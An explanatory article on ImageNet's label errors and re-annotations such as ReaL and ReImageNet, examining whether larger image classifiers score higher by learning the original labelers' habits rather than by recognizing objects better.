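# Whether larger vision models fit the quirks of the original image labels

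## How ImageNet's labels were made and re-made

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of what it shows, chosen from a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on images that people have labeled, then score it on other labeled images not used in training. Since the early 2010s, the standard source of both has been ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted by the noun each one illustrates. A model's ImageNet score measures how often it agrees with labels that people assigned years ago, some of which are wrong, incomplete or arbitrary. A model can therefore raise its score by recognizing objects better or by learning the labelers' habits.

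In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ImageNet images whose labels human checkers had overturned. On these images, the small network ResNet-18 agreed with the checkers more often than much larger networks did. One explanation they offer is that higher-capacity models, which can fit more complex patterns, had also fit the patterns in the label errors. Whether that is right depends partly on what those errors are, which in turn depends on how the labels were made.

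The version of the dataset in general use is ImageNet-1k, the 2012 edition of the data for an annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organizers kept the test labels hidden, so in practice researchers report results on the validation set instead.

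ImageNet's creators gave each image exactly one class, its original label. Later annotators relabeled the same images, and an image may have several of these corrected labels or none. Models are usually scored by top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the model's most confident class matches the label. Top-1 accuracy against the original labels is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

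### From search query to label

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For each class, they searched for its synonyms on several image search engines. To get more pictures, they added words from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

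Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query used to find an image also determined the label it would have if it entered the dataset. An image found by searching for "whippet" could be kept as a whippet or dropped, but it could not be relabeled as a greyhound.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, only filtered candidate images. They saw a set of these images with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained an object of that class. The creators wanted varied scenes, so they told workers to ignore clutter, the number of objects and whether objects were partly hidden. Several workers voted on each image, and the majority required differed by class, with "Burmese cat" needing more votes than "cat". To set the majority for each class, the creators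 had at least ten people judge an initial sample of images and used their votes to determine how much agreement the remaining images needed.

The labels looked very clean to the people who made them. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. But workers judged images against one class at a time, without choosing among all 1,000 or knowing what the other 999 were. Most of the faults that later studies found result from this.

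### Three faults

Many photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, but the format allows only one label per image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows an image labelled "pier" for which "dock", "speedboat", "sandbar" and "seashore" are also correct, and one labelled "hammer" in which the hammer lies among a screwdriver, a power drill and the rest of a carpenter's kit. The labelled object also may not be the most prominent one. When Tsipras and colleagues had workers re-annotate 10,000 validation images, the workers found objects from more than one class in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most workers chose something other than the original label as the main object.

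Workers could also accept a wrong label because they weren't shown a better one. In Beyer and colleagues' examples, a feather boa is labeled "quill" and a school bus "passenger car". Either label might seem acceptable in a yes-or-no question, but is plainly wrong when compared with the correct class. Tsipras and colleagues tested how weak this check was by repeating the original task with other class names. For nearly 40% of images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original. This happened even when they saw only one object in the image, and they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for such images. The check is weakest for fine distinctions, since a layperson shown a terrier with the name of one of the dataset's 24 terrier breeds has little reason to reject it.

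Finally, some pairs of ImageNet classes describe the same thing under different names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". Inspecting an image cannot settle which of the two labels it should have. ImageNet's creators made sure that no class was an ancestor of another in WordNet, but this did not exclude two entries for the same thing. Tsipras and colleagues found that even the Wikipedia links shown to workers for laptop and notebook computers overlapped.

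These faults matter here because they are regular. From here on, "annotation quirk" means a regular habit of the original labeling process that one can predict from the image and that departs from what a careful annotator would say. A random slip, such as a tired worker ticking the wrong square, cannot be predicted from the image. One quirk involves two ImageNet classes, "pickelhaube" (a spiked Prussian helmet) and "military uniform". A search for the helmet returns soldiers in uniform, and those pictures are labeled "pickelhaube" although most people would name the uniform as the main object. Anyone who knows how the dataset was made can guess the label from the picture, and a model that has seen enough examples might do the same. Northcutt and colleagues conclude from their own human checks that the errors in common benchmarks are mainly systematic.

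### ReaL and ReImageNet

Choosing from 1,000 classes is impractical for people, so every attempt to redo the labels has had to shorten the list, usually by using existing models. Beyer and colleagues, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, did this to produce the Reassessed Labels, or ReaL. They first used 19 classifiers to generate candidate labels for each image and added the original label. This gave about 13 candidates per image, too many to judge carefully. Five computer vision experts then labeled 256 images as a reference, and the team looked for the fewest candidates that would still cover the experts' labels. Six of the 19 models were enough, producing candidates that included 97.1% of the experts' labels and averaged 7.4 per image.

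Where all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 images for human raters. Five raters judged each image, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight candidate labels shown side by side. The team combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how error-prone each rater is and weights the votes accordingly. For images originally labeled with an animal class, which laypeople find hard, the team counted the original label as a sixth vote. The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team dropped the other 3,163 images because they ended up with no label. ReaL accuracy, the score that goes with these labels, counts a model's top-1 prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

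For ReImageNet, published in 2026, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabeled all 50,000 images from scratch. Seven annotators, trained in-house but not experts in most of the subject matter, worked through 97 groups of related classes. Before labeling a group, they studied its images, read up on the classes and wrote a working definition of each. They then drew a labeled box around every object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out at first glance. The team had originally planned to label every visible object, but gave this up when annotators began finding socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, because the labels then depended on how hard each person looked.

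Models also helped the annotators. An object detector proposed boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, suggested its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. Annotators could ignore both. The team also gave several annotators the same images without telling them, compared their answers and revised the guidelines as unclear cases came up. A second pass over the images was still under way at publication, using suggestions from multimodal language models instead of the earlier ones. The team expects it to bring only minor changes.

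Smaller efforts fall between these two. Tsipras and colleagues took the top five predictions of ten models for each of their 10,000 images, had workers remove the implausible ones, and then had other workers choose one label per object from the rest. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published multi-label annotations for 20,000 images in 2020. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to pick out 5,440 suspicious images and sent only those to human checkers. The table gives the share of images in each set that have more than one valid label, as Volkov and colleagues count them.

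| Re-annotation | Images covered | Images with several labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% |
| ReaL, Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% |

Estimates of the share of images with several labels differ threefold on largely the same images, mostly because the labeling rules differ. Northcutt's checkers could name at most two classes, the original and one alternative. In ReaL, half the images kept their single label without review, so they could not gain another. Among the images that raters reviewed, about 30% have several labels, close to the "approximately 29%" that Beyer and colleagues give. ReaL also lists both names when an object belongs to a pair of duplicate classes,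 so some of its multi-label images show only one object, such as a pair of sunglasses. ReImageNet's annotators picked one name from each such pair, which lowers the count, but other rules raise it. Every agaric is also labeled "mushroom" because broader classes are added automatically, and a woolen cardigan is labeled both "cardigan" and "wool". Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to having started with an exhaustive approach. There is probably no single true rate, because the rate depends on the rule for what deserves a label.

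### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the plain error rate vary even more, from the 0.3% estimated by ImageNet's creators to about 20%. Much of this variation comes from different definitions of error.

The figure of about 6% comes from Northcutt and colleagues' check of their 5,440 flagged images. Five workers looked at each image, and it counted as an error if fewer than three chose only the original label. That happened for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set. Most workers chose the alternative label in 1,428 of these cases, neither label in 293, and both in 597. In the other 598, no answer had a majority.

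The 6% figure is a minimum, because nobody had checked the other 89% of images. To see what the algorithm had missed, the three authors and an experienced labeler reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class. They spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the Mechanical Turk workers, and looked up any class they did not know. They found fault with 16% of the labels. If that rate holds for all the unflagged images, it adds roughly 14 percentage points to the original 6, which gives the estimate of closer to 20%.

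More than half of the faults found in that review are mild, though. In 9.1% of the images, both the original label and another label were correct; in 3.7% neither was correct, and in 3.2% only the alternative was. Without the images where both labels are valid, in both the flagged and unflagged parts, the same counts give about 10% wrong labels, or 11% with the cases on which workers could not agree. This figure is rough and rests on a sample of 1,000, but it measures something more clearly defined than the 20% does.

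That estimate is also close to the later ones. Under ReaL's labels, the original label is acceptable for 90% of the images that have any ReaL label. For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, which matches the sum of three groups in their data: 2,763 images with one valid class that differs from the original, 1,387 images with several valid classes that do not include the original, and 1,886 images that show no ImageNet class. The figure excludes images whose original label is one of several valid ones. Three studies with quite different methods therefore put the share of wrong labels at around a tenth. They would not necessarily pick out the same images, and Volkov and colleagues note that the corrections in earlier papers are inconsistent with one another.

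The creators found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images, which is harder to reconcile with this. The test and validation images were split at random from the same pool, so the low count more likely comes from how the question was asked. A checker shown a school bus with the label "passenger car" and no list of alternatives may well accept the label, and a second checker in the same position will tend to do the same.

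### What the new labels take from models

Corrected labels also have biases. The most important one for studying model size is that annotators saw models' suggestions, or saw only the images on which models disagreed.

ReaL is the more likely of the two full re-annotations to repeat quirks of the original labels. Its raters never saw 25,111 images, because the models agreed with the original label on them. Those models had learned from ImageNet's labels, so any quirk that all of them had picked up went into ReaL as a correct label. The expert review of unflagged images shows that a model's agreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is correct. The sixth vote for animals also biases ReaL toward the original labels. ReaL is therefore probably closer to the original labels than a fresh annotation would be, and a model that has learned their quirks will score somewhat higher on it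 than it should.

ReImageNet's annotators looked at every image, and the suggestions they saw came mostly from models trained on images with accompanying text. Such models are less likely to share ImageNet's quirks, though they may have others. Volkov and colleagues concede that even optional suggestions that do not name the model behind them may influence annotators. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators went back to difficult images for which GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs, and in about half the cases they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. The team reasonably takes this as evidence that the model catches human mistakes, but it is also evidence that people change their labels when they see a different answer from a model. The new labels are then used to evaluate models that include multimodal language models.

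When crowd workers are offered only the original label and one proposed by a model, they can also miss that both are wrong. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, crowd workers and experts reviewed the same 934 flagged images. The workers rejected both labels for 53 images and the experts for 99, while the workers accepted the proposed label for 205 and the experts for 165. The workers changed one image's label from "tick" to "scorpion", but it shows a camel spider, which is neither.

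The remaining bias in ReImageNet comes from how its classes are defined. The seven annotators all have a European background, and for some practices and many species they relied on what they could find online. More important, they defined each class by what its validation images show. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers in WordNet to the spikes of cereal plants, but most of its pictures are of corn; "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats and actual tigers. In such cases the team preferred to revise the name or definition and keep the images. This makes the benchmark usable, but when the original process mislabeled a whole class in the same way, the mistake can become part of the definition and no longer be counted as an error.

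## How a classifier can learn the labelers' habits

Most ImageNet classifiers are trained to predict the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

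A network gives similar outputs for pictures it cannot tell apart, so the outputs that minimize its cross-entropy loss on a group of such pictures depend on how the group's labels are distributed. Suppose a group contains only whippets, which are small racing dogs, but the dataset labels 70% of them "whippet" and 30% "greyhound". A network that assigns 99% to "whippet" and 1% to "greyhound" has an average loss of 1.39 on this group, although the dogs are all whippets. Assigning 70% and 30% gives the lowest possible average, 0.61. In general, if label k occurs with frequency p(k) and the network gives it probability q(k), the average loss is −Σ p(k) log q(k), which is smallest when q(k) = p(k) for every label. The probability of the true class does not appear in this formula, so cross-entropy pushes a network toward the probability of the original label given the image, even when that label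 is wrong.

Top-1 accuracy depends only on the class with the highest probability. For the whippets, that class is still "whippet", even though the network's probabilities now include the labeling errors. A wrong label becomes the top answer, and is scored as correct on a test with the same errors, only if a cue in the image predicts the error and the wrong label is more common than the right one among images with that cue.

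### A 30% error, random or systematic

Suppose 30 of 100 test images of whippets are labeled as greyhounds. The errors might be random, or they might be systematic. Perhaps a search for "greyhound" returned pictures of dog races, and workers accepted the whippets in them. In that case, the 30 mislabeled dogs would be the ones on a racetrack. The table compares three models.

| Model | Kind of error | Score on true classes | Score on original labels |
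|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "whippet" | Either | 100% | 70% |
| Answers "greyhound" for a random 30% | Random | 70% | 58% |
| Answers "greyhound" for dogs on a racetrack | Systematic | 70% | 100% |

The model matches the original labels on only 58% of the images because its random errors rarely fall on the same images as the labelers' random errors. The model and the labelers both give "whippet" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the images and both give "greyhound" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. A model that makes random errors at the labelers' rate therefore scores lower on both the original and the new labels than one that always gives the true class. For any error rate p below one half, its accuracy on the original labels is lower by p(1 − 2p). Only the model that uses the racetrack scores higher on the original labels and lower on the new ones.

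Real cues are less reliable, but a model can still raise its score on the original labels by following them. Suppose 40 of the 100 whippets are on a racetrack, 24 of these are recorded as greyhounds, and the other 6 errors are scattered among the remaining 60 dogs. A model that answers "greyhound" for every dog on a racetrack and "whippet" for the rest agrees with 24 + 54 = 78 original labels, compared with 70 for a model that always answers "whippet". However, its accuracy on the true classes is only 60%, compared with 100% for the model that always answers "whippet".

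Models can benefit from learning the labelers' habits only if many errors depend on something visible in the individual picture, as with the soldiers labeled "pickelhaube". Errors can be systematic without meeting this condition. The algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious images assumes that the chance of a particular error depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a tiger is more likely to be recorded as a cheetah than as a CD player, but no tiger picture is more likely than another to be mislabeled. If all errors were like this, and the true label were still the most common one for each class, the best guess at the recorded label for any picture with an unmistakable subject would be its true class. Learning the error rates would not help on such pictures. The assumption makes errors easier to find, but the errors found need not fit it.

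ImageNet has plenty of examples from which a model can learn such cues. Each class has about 1,280 training images on average, so a habit that affects 30% of a class would appear in nearly 400 images. A habit that affects only a handful of images would be much harder to learn.

### Memorized errors do not carry over to new images

Neural networks can also fit label errors that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on these training labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. The team also gave ImageNet's training images random labels, and a full-sized Inception network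 fitted 95.20% of those labels without special tuning.

This ability is often called memorization, and it is easy to confuse with learning a labeler's habit. A network that has memorized a random label has fitted something particular to one training image, which doesn't help it predict the labels of other images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks of the same design on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from a different random starting point. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident but disagreed more as training went on, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

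Different networks that learn a labeling habit tied to a visible cue should make the same mistake on new images, while memorized random errors should lead to mistakes that vary between networks. Agreement on a wrong label therefore suggests a learned habit but doesn't prove one, because the models may all confuse two breeds that look alike.

### Copying errors by group

Some errors fall between these extremes, affecting a recognizable kind of image at a certain rate. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, studied such errors by labeling CIFAR-10 images as either "animal" or "object" and changing each cat's label to "object" with 30% probability. This made about 3% of all training labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, until it fitted every training label, and then tested it on new images. It classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects,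 and its results on other animals were largely unaffected, although none of the training labels identified cats.

The network learned where the errors occur and how often, but it could not predict which cats would be mislabeled, because the errors were random. On cats, it behaves like the model in the table that scores 70% and 58%. If the test labels contained the same noise, the network would match about 58% of the cats' labels, whereas always answering "animal" would match 70%.

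Cross-entropy alone does not explain this behavior. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the output probabilities should approach the label frequencies, and the top answer for a cat would still be "animal". Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained to fit every label act more as if they pick an answer at random according to those frequencies. In a related test, they relabeled one CIFAR-10 class as another at rates from 0 to 100%, and the network's error rate on test images rose roughly in proportion. A classifier that always chose the more likely label would have made no such errors until the rate reached 50%, and above that would have given every image in the class the new label. A majority vote of several networks came much closer to this ideal.

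Nakkiran and Bansal's general conjecture explains how capacity could matter. A division of the images into groups is "distinguishable" for a type of network if such a network, trained on the same number of images with the group names as labels, could sort new images into the groups accurately. They conjecture that a network that fits all its training labels will closely reproduce the label frequencies within each group of any distinguishable division. In symbols, if L(x) is the group of image x, f(x) the prediction and y the recorded label, then the pairs (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) have nearly the same distribution. They proved a version of this for the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The support for neural networks is experimental, and they say they do not know exactly which networks and datasets the conjecture covers.

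A fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell CIFAR-10's cats from its dogs, did not reproduce the cat errors. Neither did a ResNet stopped early in training, because it had not fitted the wrong labels. A more powerful network can distinguish more groups, so it can copy errors confined to narrower ones. In the whippet example, a network that recognizes racetracks can treat the dogs on them as a separate group, most of which are labeled "greyhound". A network that doesn't recognize racetracks can't separate those dogs from other whippets, and only 30% of all whippets are labeled "greyhound". This ability to distinguish narrower groups is the best theoretical reason to expect larger models to fit annotation quirks more closely.

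Nakkiran and Bansal also checked ImageNet's own labels, without adding errors. Terriers make up 22.4% of its dogs. AlexNet, an early network with 56.5% accuracy, classified 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, and ResNet-50, with 76.1% accuracy, classified 22.9% as terriers. Both networks roughly match the label frequencies at this coarse level, though ResNet-50 is more often right about which dogs are terriers. The matching therefore occurs on real data, but this result does not test whether either network copies mistakes in the labels.

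### Does fitting noise grow with size?

Larger networks can fit more random labels. Attri and Guth varied the width of their networks (the number of units in each layer) from one sixteenth of a base size to eight times that size, and trained them on between one sixteenth and all of CIFAR-10. Networks over a broad range of widths could fit the true labels. Fitting random labels required a width that grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images, so doubling the images meant using about a third more width.

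A network considered small in ImageNet comparisons may still be able to memorize labels. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly corrupted labels fit nearly all of them at every level of corruption tested. Its accuracy on clean test labels fell as more training labels were corrupted. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, so this result does not show how much ResNet-18 can memorize there.

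However, fitting more noise does not necessarily make a network less accurate. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) added noise to part of the training data and compared networks of different sizes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks had to be larger to reach the best validation accuracy when some examples were noisy. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they saw no relation between size and validation accuracy. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others.

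How much label noise a network fits depends on how it is trained as well as on its size. In the same experiments, networks trained on partly random labels reached their best validation accuracy before they had fitted most of the training labels. Their validation accuracy then fell as they fitted the noise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

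In several later studies, the effect of size changes direction. As networks grow, their test error can fall, rise to a peak around the size where they can just fit every training label, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports it for ResNet-18s of varying size on CIFAR-10. Mislabeling 10% or 20% of the training images raised the peak and moved it toward larger networks, but beyond the peak, test error again fell as networks grew. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the same improvement beyond the peak in networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers, although in some settings the strength of regularization mattered more than size.

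Double descent is a doubtful explanation for differences among published ImageNet models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected when training stops early, and it generally does not appear in studies that scale up vision transformers, one of the two main types of image network. The same paper warns that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity, so curves plotted against it can mislead.

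*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) provides the clearest evidence that size can hurt. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman trained networks of many widths on noisy labels, including ResNet-34s and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With enough noise, the test loss rose again at the largest widths, which they call the "final ascent", so a network of intermediate width had the lowest loss. With the full CIFAR-10 training set and 40% noise, the final ascent occurred when the wrong labels depended on the true class, but not when they were spread evenly over the classes. Class-dependent noise caused it even at 30%. On CIFAR-100, the kind of noise made no obvious difference.

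Their explanation splits the expected test loss of a simplified linear model into three parts: a systematic error that shrinks as the model widens, a variance that would exist even with clean labels, and a variance due to label noise. The clean variance rises and then falls with width, while the noise variance keeps rising. The noise variance depends on the amount of noise relative to the number of training examples, so more data should weaken the effect. This matched their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 60% evenly spread noise, where the final ascent appeared when they used one twentieth of the images but not when they used a fifth. Stronger regularization made the ascent more pronounced, because it helped networks of intermediate width most.

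These results make it plausible that a large model could do worse than a smaller one on correct labels, but they do not show that large models learn annotation quirks. Final ascent is a rise in loss, which can come from overconfidence while the model's top predictions stay the same. It also appeared with far fewer training images than ImageNet has, and at noise levels well above ImageNet's, where about a tenth of the labels are wrong. Most of these studies used label errors that were random within each class. At the rates used, copying such errors would lower a model's score on the original labels as well as the corrected ones. A test of the claim about quirks would need errors that depend on the image, networks that differ only in size, and scores against both sets of labels.

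### Why it is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits in the classical sense when it fits its training examples better but does worse on unseen examples from the same source. A model that has learned a labeling habit does better on unseen validation images, because their labels contain the same habit. Northcutt and colleagues point out that accuracy on the original test labels can keep improving as models capture more of the label errors. Comparing training accuracy with validation accuracy, the usual check for overfitting, cannot detect the habit because it affects both, so detecting it requires labels from a different process.

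Northcutt and colleagues give three possible reasons why high-capacity models do worse on corrected labels. The models may fit noise in the training labels, their designs may have been chosen by their scores on the noisy validation set, and they may be more sensitive to the change from original to corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues leave open how much each reason contributes.

Northcutt and colleagues cite Arpit and colleagues for a phenomenon similar to fitting the training labels, but that paper supports them only in part. It shows that regularization can curb memorization, but its experiments on size found that noise either required a larger network or made no difference. A direct test would be to correct the training labels, retrain the same architectures with the same settings, and score them on the corrected test labels. If the large models had learned their errors from the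 training labels, most of their disadvantage should disappear. A test requiring less work would be to add an artificial habit to the training labels, such as labeling every whippet on a racetrack a greyhound, and measure which sizes of network learn it.

**Choosing designs by their validation score** could produce the same pattern over many years of research. Researchers keep the architectures, learning rates and training schedules that score best on the original validation labels. If two designs recognize objects equally well, the one whose mistakes happen to match the recorded labels scores higher, and others build on it. Newer designs also tend to be larger, so the result would look like an effect of size. But each trial returns only a score, which carries much less information about the labels than training does. Selection probably works mainly by favoring designs that are good at learning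 habits from the training labels, which makes it hard to separate from the first explanation. Comparing old and new designs of equal size would help, as would scoring models on new images labeled by the original procedure. On new images, a model would lose any advantage that came from accidental errors in the 50,000 validation labels but keep any that came from learning the labelers' habits.

**Sensitivity to the change of labels** could lower large models' accuracy even if they had learned no labeling errors. New annotators apply different rules, and their labels have different class frequencies. A model with finely adjusted boundaries between classes might lose more accuracy from such a change than a cruder model would. To test this, researchers could change the test labels in ways that correct no mistakes, such as altering how often each class appears or applying a different but equally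 valid rule to images with two correct labels. If large models also lose more accuracy than smaller ones under these changes, sensitivity is a good explanation. If they lose more only when annotators correct mistakes, the training labels are the more likely source.

Northcutt and colleagues compared published models that others had trained on the original labels, and changed only the labels used to score them. Their results are therefore compatible with all three explanations. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that also control how the models are trained and chosen.

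## Evidence that models guess which valid label was recorded

Photographs with several correct labels offer a simpler test for learned habits than mislabeled ones do. If a picture shows a hammer and a nail, a model that recognizes both still has to choose one, and top-1 accuracy counts only the original label as correct. Recognizing the objects better does not settle the choice, so if a model names the original label more often than a random choice among the correct ones would, it must be using some other regularity. Researchers looked for such a regularity in two 2020 studies.

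### The unbiased oracle

Beyer and colleagues asked whether models pick among the valid labels at random or have learned which one is likely to be the original. For comparison, they defined an "unbiased oracle", an imaginary model that knows all of an image's ReaL labels and names one at random. They applied it to images whose original label is among the ReaL labels. If such an image has k ReaL labels, the oracle names the original with probability 1/k, so its expected accuracy on a class is the average of 1/k over those images in the class.

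Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard on it. ImageNet has a class for each of the four objects. If ReaL lists all four, the oracle has a 1/4 chance of naming the original label, so it scores 25% on such pictures even though its answer is always correct. In the class "desktop computer", 87% of the images also have the label "monitor" and 78% have "computer keyboard". The oracle averages 29.9% on this class.

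Beyer and colleagues then kept only the classes on which the oracle scores below 90%, because the choice of label matters there. They also left out fine-grained animal classes, where the extra labels may be raters' mistakes. This left 253 classes. Some belong to pairs of near-synonyms, such as "promontory" and "cliff", and others name things that often appear together, such as keyboards and desks.

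The table compares the oracle with three networks on five of these classes. VGG-16 is a 16-layer network from 2014. Assemble-ResNet-152 is a ResNet improved with several published techniques. Noisy Student is a much larger network that learned partly from labels produced by an earlier network.

| Class | Oracle | VGG-16 | Assemble-ResNet-152 | Noisy Student | Most frequent other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
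| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% | monitor (87%), keyboard (78%) |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | German shepherd (5%), holster (5%) |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% | car wheel (40%), grille (17%) |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% | zucchini (20%), bell pepper (9%) |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | chain (12%), sweatshirt (2%) |

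Noisy Student beats the oracle on all five classes, by 12 to 41 percentage points. Each class has at most 50 validation images, so some leads come from very few images. The percentages for "desktop computer" correspond to 45 images. Noisy Student matched the original label on 32 of them, and the oracle would match it on 13 or 14 on average. On "swing", Assemble-ResNet-152 leads the oracle by about three images.

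Beyer and colleagues sorted each model's accuracies on all 253 classes and plotted them as a curve. The curves for Noisy Student and BiT-L, a large ResNet pretrained on additional data, lie above the oracle's. Beyer and colleagues infer that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labeling procedure.

### Is a random pick the best a model could do?

They assume that, without labeling bias, no model could exceed the oracle's accuracy on a class. That holds for the average over classes but not for each class. Suppose four nearly identical photographs of the desk each had a different one of the four labels, and nothing in the pictures indicated which. A model that always answered "desktop computer" would score 100% on that class and zero on "monitor", "computer keyboard" and "desk". Its average would be 25%, the same as the oracle's, and no strategy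 could do better. Noisy Student's 71.1% on "desktop computer" could therefore reflect a preference for that answer, which would lower its accuracy on the other three classes.

The curves largely address this objection, because a model whose curve lies above the oracle's throughout also has a higher average. But they don't account for classes outside the set that share pictures with classes in it. For example, "muzzle" is one of the 253, but Beyer and colleagues excluded the dog breeds. If a model predicts "muzzle" for every muzzled dog, the comparison includes its gains on "muzzle" but not any losses on the breeds.

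Muzzles also show how a bias can arise when labelers make no mistakes. A search for "muzzle" returns muzzled dogs, while a search for "German shepherd" presumably returns few of them. A picture of a muzzled German shepherd therefore probably came from the search for "muzzle", although both labels are correct. A model can match the original label by answering "muzzle" whenever it sees one, and Noisy Student's 100% is consistent with that rule. Because the rule reflects how the creators collected the pictures, it raises the score without improving recognition. Its answers are still correct, unlike those of a model that has learned to label whippets on a racetrack as greyhounds.

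### Better guessing or better recognition?

VGG-16's results weaken the claim about progress. Its accuracy is twice the oracle's on "desktop computer" and also higher than the oracle's on "convertible". If beating the oracle is a sign of guessing the original label, a network from 2014 was already doing it. VGG-16 falls below the oracle on the other three classes, but this does not show that it guesses less well, because it often misidentifies objects and the oracle never does.

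To separate recognition from guessing, let r be the share of images for which a model names any valid label, and let s be the share of those valid answers that match the original label. On images whose original label is valid, the model's accuracy against that label is r × s. Better recognition raises r, and better guessing raises s. For the oracle, r is 1, and s on "desktop computer" is 29.9%.

Under ReaL, VGG-16 predicts a valid label for about 81% of all images and Noisy Student for about 91%. If the same rates held for "desktop computer", s would be about 74% for VGG-16 and a little over 78% for Noisy Student. Most of the 11-point difference between the models would then come from recognition, and their guessing would differ by only about 4 points. The true rates for this class may well differ from the overall ones. But showing that guessing drove progress would require evidence that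 s rose from older models to newer ones, which a comparison with the oracle doesn't measure.

### Prominence as an explanation

A model could also beat a random pick by naming whatever stands out most. If a picture has a large cucumber in front and some zucchini behind it, most people would call it a picture of a cucumber, and the original label is probably "cucumber" too. A model that gives the same answer for that reason hasn't learned a quirk of the labels.

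Volkov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this explains everything. They write that the original label typically follows the search query and often does not name the visually dominant object. In the re-annotation by Tsipras and colleagues, the original label differed from the workers' choice of main object in 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects.

Nine workers made those choices for each image, and their majority answers determined how many objects it contained and which label described the main one. A car and its wheel counted as two objects. The team then compared these answers with the predictions of ImageNet-trained networks from AlexNet (56.5% accuracy) to EfficientNet-B7 (84.6%).

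On the 2,156 images with objects from several classes, every network's accuracy against the original labels was roughly ten points lower. The drop almost disappeared when the team accepted the label of any object in the image. The networks therefore recognized objects about as well in these images as in others, but sometimes named an object other than the one originally labeled. Choosing randomly among the objects would have lowered accuracy much more, since a random choice matches the original label at most half the time.

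Naming the main object is a better strategy than choosing at random. The workers' answer differed from the original label on 650 of the 2,156 images, so a model that always gave their answer would match the original label on at most 70%. A large part of the lead over the oracle could therefore come from naming the main object.

The networks seem to do better than always naming the main object, which gives an s of at most 70%. If each network names a valid object on these images at a rate equal to its overall accuracy, and loses exactly ten points by choosing one other than the recorded label, then s is about 82% for AlexNet and 88% for EfficientNet-B7. These estimates are rough, because the ten-point drop is approximate and may differ between the networks. They suggest that guessing the recorded label improved somewhat from AlexNet to EfficientNet-B7, but much less than recognition did, since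 overall accuracy rose by 28 points.

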